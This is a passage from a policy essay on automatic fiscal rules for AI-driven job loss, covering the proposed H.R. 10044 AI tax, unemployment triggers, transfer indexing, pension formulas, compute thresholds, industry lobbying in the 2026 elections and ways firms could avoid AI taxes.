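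The bill has not moved far. It was referred to two House committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026), and in October CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* still listed it as a proposal.

### How many jobs the tax would pay for

At these rates the tax would hardly affect a firm's choice between a person and AI. On the $40 task that AI does for $4, a 3% tax comes to 12 cents. Any substantial effect on unemployment would have to come from the jobs the revenue funds through grants from a new Work Protection Administration.

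The gain of this loop depends on how steeply the tax rate rises with unemployment, how much AI revenue there is to tax, and how much each public job costs. Suppose a public job costs $60,000 a year, including health cover. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so reducing unemployment by one point takes 1.7 million jobs, which cost $102 billion a year. Suppose also the tax rate rises by one percentage point for each point of unemployment above 5%.

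If taxable AI revenue is $200 billion, each extra point on the tax rate raises $2 billion and pays for about 33,000 jobs. The gain is then about 0.02, and a 5-point rise in unemployment ends at 4.9 points. If AI revenue is ten times as large, the gain is about 0.2 and the rise ends at 4.2 points. To reach a gain of 4, the tax on $2 trillion of revenue would have to rise by about 20 percentage points for each point of unemployment that remained. It would settle at around 23%, enough to pay for the 6.8 million jobs that bring the rise down to one point. (This ignores any fall in AI use as the tax rises, and the fifth of the money that the bill allows for training.)

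Casar argues for taxing AI sales because they would grow along with unemployment, which would strengthen the loop as the problem got worse. Cheap AI weakens this argument. If a person needs an hour for the $40 task, AI that replaces one full-time worker brings in about $8,000 a year. A 3% tax on that raises $240, so 250 people would have to lose their jobs to fund one new job. For the tax on the AI that replaced each worker to fund a new job for that worker, the rate would have to be 750%. The firm would still save $6 on each task and would automate anyway, so such a tax could work in principle. At any lower rate, funding a job for every displaced worker would also require revenue from AI that replaces nobody.

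The bill favours permanent, full-time jobs in which a person performs the main duties, which makes it more relevant to human influence than a cash payment. But the tax rate falls as unemployment falls. A city that hired permanent childcare staff while unemployment was at 8% might have to dismiss them as the labour market recovered and the fund shrank.

Supporters also see the tax as insurance in case predictions prove wrong. In the press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Brown University computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of jobs. The 3% base rate would raise $6 billion on $200 billion of revenue. A flat rate high enough to deal with mass unemployment would burden AI companies even if that unemployment never came.

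### What the unemployment rate misses

Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 590 have jobs and 30 are looking for one, so the unemployment rate is 4.8%. AI then replaces 30 of the workers. If they all look for new jobs, the rate doubles to 9.7%. If they all give up immediately, the official rate rises only to 5.1%, although just as many people have lost their jobs. U-4 initially captures this loss and rises to 9.7%, because it includes people who gave up for lack of jobs. But it excludes anyone who hasn't looked for work in the past year. After a year, U-4 therefore also falls to 5.1%, and the AI tax returns almost to its base rate even though 30 fewer people have jobs.

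Neither measure captures lower pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people whom AI can replace keep working, but move to tasks that AI does not do and earn less. Unemployment in that economy is always zero, so a tax tied to it would stay at its base rate while a large group of workers became poorer. H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study lower pay, shorter hours and temporary work, but the findings would not change the tax rate.

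Another option is to tie the rate to layoffs that AI causes. That would prevent an ordinary recession from raising the tax, but someone would have to decide which layoffs count. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* treats reliable attribution as a key uncertainty in the six bills on AI and work that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Existing counts of AI layoffs are far too erratic to set a tax rate. A rate proportional to the job cuts that employers blame on AI each month would have fallen by 97% between May and October 2026.

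A rule can also use a company's own figures instead of national statistics, so the tax rate can change without waiting for unemployment to rise. In RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Carter Price proposes an additional tax on business profit that depends on profit per worker. His example is a company with $1 million of profit and 100 employees, or $10,000 per worker. If it brings in AI and keeps only ten people, profit per worker rises to $100,000 and the company enters a higher tax bracket.

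How much protection this gives depends on where the brackets start. Suppose the extra tax is 10% of profit above $50,000 per worker. With ten employees, the company would owe $50,000 on $500,000 of taxable profit. Keeping an eleventh would save $5,000 in tax, but that incentive would stop at 20 employees, where profit per worker is $50,000. The first 80 layoffs would therefore not increase the company's tax. Lower brackets would protect more of those jobs, but would also reach firms that are profitable for reasons unrelated to AI. Price accepts that AI may be efficient enough for some companies to replace people despite the tax.

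### Triggers and delay

A rule can also trigger a policy when unemployment reaches a set level. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill under which unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters would trigger an automatic response across the whole government. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a narrower bill in October. According to CBS News, it would provide 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that its co-sponsors include Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

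A trigger is easy to understand, but a tiny difference in the data can determine whether it takes effect. Schatz's rule would do nothing after two quarters at 5.4% but respond in full after two at 5.6%. The trigger's level also matters. Since the Second World War, US unemployment has reached 8.5% only in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis and 2020. AI could displace millions of people without pushing unemployment that high, particularly if many of them stopped looking for work.

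Waiting for two quarters of data filters out brief spikes but delays the response. For example, in the recession that began in December 2007, unemployment averaged 5.3% in the second quarter of 2008, 6.0% in the third and 6.9% in the fourth. Schatz's condition would have been met only with the figures published in January 2009, more than a year after the recession started. By then, the monthly rate had already passed 7%.

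Delay also limits how strong a continuous rule can safely be. If the rule responds each year to the previous year's unemployment, a gain of 0.5 cuts the same 5-point rise to 2.5 points, after which it returns to 3.75 and settles at about 3.3. At a gain of 1, the rise disappears in the second year, so the support disappears in the third, the full 5 points return, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A gain of 4 would overshoot severely.

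Moving in smaller steps can prevent this. Suppose the rule still aims to remove four points for each point that remains, but moves only a fifth of the way towards that target each year. At 5 points of extra unemployment the target is 20, so in the first year the rule removes 4 and leaves 1. The next target is 4, which the rule is already removing, so nothing changes after that. Real policymakers would not know the gain precisely enough to hit the right level in one step, but they could use a strong rule if they phased it in.

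A slow rule still helps little if people lose influence before it takes effect. In the model with the threshold θ, a rule that took effect after three units of time would be just too late for the old policy to reverse the decline.

### Prices or output

The choice of index matters even more for a transfer, because AI might make the economy grow very fast. The table shows what a payment of $12,000 a year would be after ten years under each indexing method, starting from US output of about $94,000 per head. All amounts are in today's prices.

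| Real growth per head | Payment indexed to prices | Its share of output per head | Payment indexed to output | Its share of output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $12,000 | 13% | $12,000 | 13% |
| 2% a year for ten years | $12,000 | 10.5% | $14,600 | 13% |
| 10% a year for ten years | $12,000 | 5% | $31,100 | 13% |

At ordinary growth rates, the difference takes decades to become serious. Britain tied its basic state pension to prices alone from 1980, having previously raised it with earnings whenever they grew faster. Over the next three decades, the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. At 10% growth, a price-indexed transfer would lose a larger share of its relative value within five years.

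Nobody on the price-indexed payment becomes poorer in absolute terms as long as the price index fits what they buy, but it may not fit. Suppose rent makes up a third of the official basket of goods, and AI halves the price of everything else while rents double. The index does not move, since a third of 2 plus two thirds of 0.5 is 1. Someone who spends half her income on rent would need 25% more money to live as before, but her payment would not change. A well-indexed transfer could plausibly fail this way, because automated industries might outbid people for land, among other things.

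Output indexing protects against relative disempowerment as well, but it costs more. Paying $12,000 to every American adult takes about 10% of output today. With 10% annual growth, that share would fall to about 4% after ten years under price indexing but stay at 10% under output indexing. An output-indexed payment would also fall in a recession. Legislators could prevent this by guaranteeing the higher of the price-indexed and output-indexed amounts, though the transfer would then take a growing share of output in every downturn.

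### When the required tax keeps rising

The same choice determines whether the tax that pays for a transfer should rise or fall as AI improves. Jackson and Kanik divide workers into three groups. AI can replace the first, such as customer service staff and routine coders. The second, such as machine learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. The third, such as doctors and teachers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it. As AI becomes more productive, the first group's wages fall, the second group's rise faster than output, and the third group's rise in line with output.

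During the transition, the ratio of the engineers' wages to those of replaceable workers depends only on AI productivity, not on the number of people in each group. If building AI relies equally on the two kinds of labour, the model's equations imply that a 10% increase in AI productivity raises the ratio by 21%.

Jackson and Kanik then ask what tax on the engineers would compensate the workers whom AI can replace. If the aim is to keep those workers' consumption at its pre-AI level, the tax rises and then falls. If the aim is for everyone to gain in the same proportion, the tax rises throughout the transition. An example with invented wages and equal numbers of engineers and replaceable workers shows why.

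| Replaceable worker's hourly wage | Engineer's hourly wage | Tax that keeps the first at $40 | Tax that shares gains proportionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $80 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 | $100 | 10% | 13% |
| $25 | $160 | 9% | 23% |
| $20 | $400 | 5% | 30% |

In the last row, the engineer is now so rich that 5% of her pay brings the other worker back to $40. Sharing the gains proportionally means keeping the original ratio of one to two, so the two must end up with $140 and $280, and she pays $120. A government that fixed today's best rate in law would therefore fall further behind the second aim over time. It would need a rule that tied the rate to wages or output, since a rule tied to unemployment would do nothing in this model.

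The result relies on the strong assumptions that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so even a high rate does not reduce output, and that AI itself is untaxed. The paper also considers a monopoly that makes AI and collects the profits. When firms first adopt AI, the monopoly's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI competes with, so a profit tax alone cannot fully compensate those workers until later. An indexed tax on AI companies might therefore raise too little in the early years, when people still have the most political leverage, and plenty afterwards.

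### Two pension formulas

Pensions have used automatic formulas the longest. In 1972 the US Congress voted to raise Social Security pensions automatically with prices from 1975. The law did this by raising the percentages in the formula that converts a worker's past pay into a pension, and the same formula applied to people who had not yet retired.

Suppose a pension formula pays 40% of average past pay, so that someone who averaged $1,000 a month gets $400. If prices and wages then rise by 10%, that retiree should get $440, and raising the percentage from 40 to 44 achieves that. But a new retiree whose average pay has risen to $1,100 also gets 44%, or $484. This is 21% more than the original $400, because the formula counts inflation twice. The real calculation averaged pay over many years, which reduced the effect.

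The designers had expected low inflation, under which other features of the formula roughly offset the error. Then inflation surged. For an average earner who retired at 65, the pension rose from about a third of previous pay in 1970 to about half in 1980, although Congress had also voted for some large increases itself. In 1977 Congress corrected the formula by linking new pensions to wages and existing ones to prices. Because the rule was automatic, it had repeated the error every year without a vote, and the error became serious only under conditions the designers had considered unlikely. A formula for AI would face a wider range of conditions, so legislators would need to test it against falling prices, 10% growth and mass withdrawal from the labour force before relying on it.

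Sweden adopted a different kind of rule in 2001. Its pension agency compares the assets of the main public pension, including the value of future contributions, with its liabilities. Pensions normally follow an index of average incomes. If assets fall below liabilities, the agency multiplies the index's growth factor by the ratio of assets to liabilities. With assets at 97% of liabilities and incomes 4% higher, the index rises by only about 0.9%, since 1.04 × 0.97 is 1.0088. The slower growth reduces liabilities until the system balances again.

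This loop worked after the financial crisis. It cut pensions by about 3% in 2010, 4% in 2011 and 3% in 2014, and the system stayed solvent. Politicians softened the first cut by averaging the value of the pension fund over three years and lowering pensioners' income tax, but they kept the rule.

Sweden's formula protects the pension system's finances by adjusting pensions. Contributions are a percentage of pay, so they would shrink if AI replaced workers and total wages fell. The formula could then reduce pensions while the economy boomed. A transfer designed the same way would make people poorer as AI took over their work. To protect them, the rule would have to hold the payment steady and adjust something else, such as a tax on profits.

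### Updating the compute threshold

European law lets officials change the compute threshold but contains no formula for doing so. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. By December 2026 the Commission had not changed the number. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

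A formula would be faster, but lawmakers would first have to decide what the threshold should keep constant. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 FLOP becomes about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. But if lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years, about 144 times the lower threshold.

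The law supports both readings. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the presumption concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that standard keeps rising. Kumar and Manning, who forecast how many models would exceed the existing thresholds, also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could plan for. But it would stop covering models that were at the frontier two years earlier, however dangerous they remained. If the aim is to find dangerous models, a falling threshold makes more sense, even though it would cover a growing number of developers.

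Neither formula would create a balancing loop against displacement, because replacing claims handlers with AI doesn't change training efficiency or the size of the largest training run.

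## Whether the numbers hold against lobbying, avoidance and foreign competition

An indexed tax rate rises automatically, but lawmakers can repeal the indexing and companies can find ways to avoid the tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that limits on AI, including taxes on its revenue, "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", for two reasons. First, limits reduce the value AI can produce, and the larger the loss, the more companies gain by getting round them. Second, limits work badly if only some countries adopt them. A country that limits AI may protect its own people's influence but fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies end up being those where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues still think limits could be useful steps towards something more robust.

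### What a firm gains by evading a tax

The $40 task from earlier sections shows how the first reason applies to a tax. A firm that would automate despite the tax saves the amount of the tax by evading it. If the tax is high enough that the firm would otherwise keep the person, evasion saves the difference between the person's cost and the AI's.

As AI gets cheaper, firms gain more from evading a tax high enough to keep people at work and less from evading a low one. When AI costs $4 a task, a firm with a million such tasks a year saves $400,000 by evading a 10% tax and $36 million by evading the higher tax. It could spend most of that $36 million on lawyers and engineers and still come out ahead. When AI costs $0.40 a task, the firm saves $40,000 by evading the 10% tax and $39.6 million by evading the higher one.

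However, a strong incentive to evade does not always lead to evasion. Employers would also gain by hiding wages from tax officials, but most don't, partly because their employees have payslips and want the pension rights that come with declared wages. AI systems don't receive payslips, so evasion depends largely on whether anyone else can see what a firm is doing with them.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

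Companies can also try to stop a tax or regulation from passing, and some spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. An affiliated non-profit urged Congress to override state AI laws (Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*). A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its non-profit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups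 pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections.

Public First spent over $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. Voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed and at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates who were going to win anyway.

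The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from official records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Money didn't decide the race in any simple way, but we can't know how Bores would have done without the attacks. State politicians had weakened his law considerably before the primary.

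Bores's defeat also set off a reaction, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. According to Sledge, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. But a group linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had considered safe. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good.

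In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe the Democrats' victory as a rejection of the tech industry's donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to Republicans. But the Democrats also benefited from a strong national swing, so we can't tell from the result how many votes AI changed.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. The laws in California, New York and Illinois that the group wanted Congress to override were still on the books at the end of the year.

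Federal bills to tax AI had not passed either, but their failure is not good evidence that the industry's spending worked, since most bills fail without anyone spending millions against them. Opponents also have an advantage because a federal law normally needs the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature, and they can block it at any one of these points. Tax bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation, but they still need to pass the House and get the president's signature.

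The split between the networks may not extend to taxes. Public First's donors want safety rules, which Anthropic can accept more easily than a charge on every sale. H.R. 10044 would tax AI to fund public jobs. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar lists mostly unions and advocacy groups as the bill's supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, and they have far less to spend.

### Ways out of a tax on AI

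If a tax did pass, firms could first try to lower their bills by changing the unit it applies to. Suppose a provider processes 10 million tokens for a law firm and owes $1 per million, or $10. If it redesigns its models so that each token covers twice as much text, the same documents come to 5 million tokens and the tax falls to $5.

*Position*, which proposes a token tax, describes subtler ways to avoid it. A provider could report the lowest count when the same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, as it often can. It could also hide the tokens that a model uses for reasoning, or charge customers for an expensive model while running a cheap one. *Position* proposes that cloud companies check the counts against their own records, though a company such as Google, which owns both a cloud business and its models, would be checking its own figures. If that failed, officials would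 charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway has taxed oil companies on standard prices. As a last resort, an auditor would get access to the model itself. *Position* concedes that only the audit would work at present, because nobody has solved the technical problems of the other two methods.

H.R. 10044 avoids much of this by using AI revenue whenever that gives a higher tax. But companies can understate their AI revenue. A software company that adds AI to a $50 office subscription can claim that $49 of the price is for the office software. The bill's other calculation, based on the market value of the tokens, might then give a higher tax, but tokens sold only in a bundle have no obvious market price.

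A firm can avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to use. Casar's bill would tax a firm that runs such a model to cut workforce costs, but that purpose could be difficult to prove. For example, an insurer that stopped replacing claims handlers who retired could say that it had adopted the model to settle claims faster. *Position* suggests an international registry of advanced chips to find such firms, but knowing who owns the chips wouldn't reveal how the owners use them.

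Whether a company gains by avoiding the tax depends on the rate. Suppose an insurer pays $400,000 a year in model fees. A 3% tax would add $12,000, which is less than the cost of the engineers it would need to run its own model. A 900% tax would add $3.6 million, which is enough to pay for them.

Companies could also use foreign suppliers to avoid a token tax. Technology companies already shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and patents to subsidiaries there. *Position* proposes charging the token tax where the customer is, so that moving a data centre abroad wouldn't avoid it. But the customer can move its own work. An American insurer could open a claims office abroad, use AI there and send the decisions home, without anyone in the United States buying tokens.

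| Way out | Proposal that anticipates it |
|---|---|
| Longer tokens or false counts | H.R. 10044, through its revenue calculation |
| AI bundled with other products | H.R. 10044 in part, through the market value of tokens |
| An open-weight model run in-house | H.R. 10044, if the model cuts workforce costs |
| Data centres abroad | *Position*, by taxing where the customer is |
| Finished work bought from abroad | *The AI Layoff Trap*, which mentions a charge on imports |

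The import charge would be the hardest to administer, because a customs official can't tell how much AI went into, say, a letter settling a claim. The charge on data centres' electricity proposed in H.R. 10102 would be easier to administer, because officials can read a meter, but a company could avoid it by serving American customers from data centres in Canada.

### Canada's digital tax

Canada tried to tax foreign technology companies where their customers were. Its digital services tax was 3% of their revenue from certain online services, and the government intended to keep it until an international treaty replaced it (KPMG (2025)). The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada over the tax, and on 29 June Canada withdrew it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025). Parliament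 formally repealed the tax in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026)).

A rough calculation shows how weak Canada's position was. Its Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise about C$7 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, so an extra 1% tariff would have come to over C$5 billion a year, though American buyers would have paid part of it.

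American companies couldn't escape the tax by relocating, because it followed their Canadian users. This gave them a reason to fight the tax itself, and their government had the means to do it. A token tax that followed the customer would invite the same response. *Position* therefore recommends that countries act in groups, and points to the European Union, which passed its data protection law and AI Act despite American opposition. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments asked the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, to plan further work on taxing the digital economy in October 2026.

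### The global minimum tax

The 15% minimum tax on corporate profits has survived similar pressure, though with a large exemption. It applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. More than 130 countries agreed on it in 2021, and over 60 had enacted it by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

Suppose such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Governments can collect another €10 million to bring the total to 15%. (The real calculation first exempts some profit, depending on local staff and equipment.) The low-tax country can take the €10 million itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. The company therefore saves little by moving its profit, and the low-tax country forgoes revenue that others can collect. Countries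 can still compete through subsidies, since the rules treat some tax credits more favourably than low rates.

The United States has pushed in both directions. Hungary blocked the European version in June 2022, and three weeks later the Biden administration gave notice that it was ending the US tax treaty with Hungary. Hungary dropped its veto that December. Világgazdaság's *Félpénz jött be az adóból* (2026) notes that some people think the dispute was only a pretext for ending the treaty.

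In June 2025 the Trump administration persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American companies from the global minimum tax, in return for dropping a "revenge tax" from its budget bill, according to Transport Topics. On 5 January 2026 the wider group of countries agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of the rules (Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026)).

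But the exemption still lets countries charge top-up taxes on profits made within their borders, as Weil explains in *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side by Side Package*. Ireland can still collect 15% from American companies on their Irish profits. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, the campaigners Milin and Georges prefer this result to abandoning the tax, which seems fair.

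### Taxes that gain supporters

Ireland at first refused to join the agreement because its 12.5% rate had attracted so many multinationals, but it now has good reason to defend the 15% rate. A Deloitte partner estimates that the new rate brought in about €2 billion in 2026, and the finance department expects up to €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year after that, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). Hungary's tax raised only 54% of what its finance ministry had forecast, but the government now plans to raise its own rate for large companies from 9% to 15%. Canada gave up its tax before regular collection began, so no public service yet depended on the money.

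Older taxes show that raising revenue isn't enough to protect a tax from repeal. Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in 2012 and cut income tax to compensate households. A new government repealed the carbon price two years later but kept the tax cut, so households had nothing to lose from the repeal. American workers, by contrast, earn the right to a Social Security pension by paying payroll tax. Franklin Roosevelt designed it this way to make it hard for later politicians to abolish. The combined rate for employers and workers has risen from 2% in 1937 to 12.4%.

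Value added tax, a sales tax that firms collect at each stage of production, has withstood foreign competition better than most taxes. Governments charge it on imports and refund it on exports, so domestic firms aren't at a disadvantage to foreign ones in either market. Britain's standard rate has doubled since 1973, from 10% to 20%. Trump also attacked European VAT in 2025, but no government repealed it. Unlike Canada's new tax, VAT funds a large part of public spending.

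Standards can gain supporters too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Within five years, governments had tightened the rule to require rich countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996. DuPont, the largest producer, had once opposed controls but came to support them because it expected to sell the replacements. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so countries gained no advantage by staying out.

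These cases are well-known successes and failures, not a random sample, and almost any tax that has lasted will turn out to have supporters. Still, they suggest that a number is more likely to last when particular people would lose money if it fell, when no one can avoid it by moving abroad, and when many countries apply it together. Popularity isn't enough without legal protection, which is why Alaska's governor could halve a popular dividend.

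It would be hard to build lasting political support for an automation tax. If the tax leads firms to keep workers, it raises little revenue, so it funds few recipients who would defend it. Its natural supporters are the people whose jobs it saves, and their number will shrink as AI takes over more tasks despite the tax. If firms automate and pay the tax, the revenue can win supporters, but the government then comes to depend on the companies it is taxing. Ireland's fiscal watchdog has already warned about this kind of dependence. Without its exceptional corporate tax receipts, the country would have had a deficit of almost €11 billion in 2026.

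### Does AI wealth make a higher rate harder to pass?

The 3% tax in H.R. 10044 would cost the industry $6 billion a year on $200 billion of AI revenue. A $54 million campaign, the size of Leading the Future's, would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a single year's tax by 0.9 percentage points. If revenue were $2 trillion, the tax would be $60 billion, and the industry could justify spending ten times as much for the same reduction. A higher tax rate would also increase the amount worth spending. Companies would therefore have more reason, and more money, to oppose a higher tax as AI revenue grows and the case for that tax gets stronger.

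The elections of 2026 suggest that money does not translate directly into votes. As AI became more visible, more people turned against it, and by autumn the largest industry network was avoiding close races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's money. His organisation supports Casar's bill, so he is not neutral, but the industry's retreat is consistent with his view. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of leaving out this kind of public resistance. However, these voters resisted before AI had displaced many of them, when most still had jobs.

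Companies probably have more influence over details that few voters follow. New York weakened the duties and penalties attached to its threshold of 10^26 FLOP without changing the threshold itself. The minimum tax rate is still 15%, but the tax now applies much less to American companies. Judging whether a number has held therefore requires checking what it still applies to.

Passing an early law with a low rate and scheduled increases could help supporters of an automation tax, because the obstacles that make a federal tax hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. But governments can cancel scheduled increases. Britain planned for its carbon price to reach £30 a tonne by 2020, but in 2014, worried about the cost to industry, the government decided to freeze its own tax at £18. Coal power collapsed anyway, but an automation tax frozen at a similarly early stage would have much less effect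 where AI costs a tenth as much as a person.
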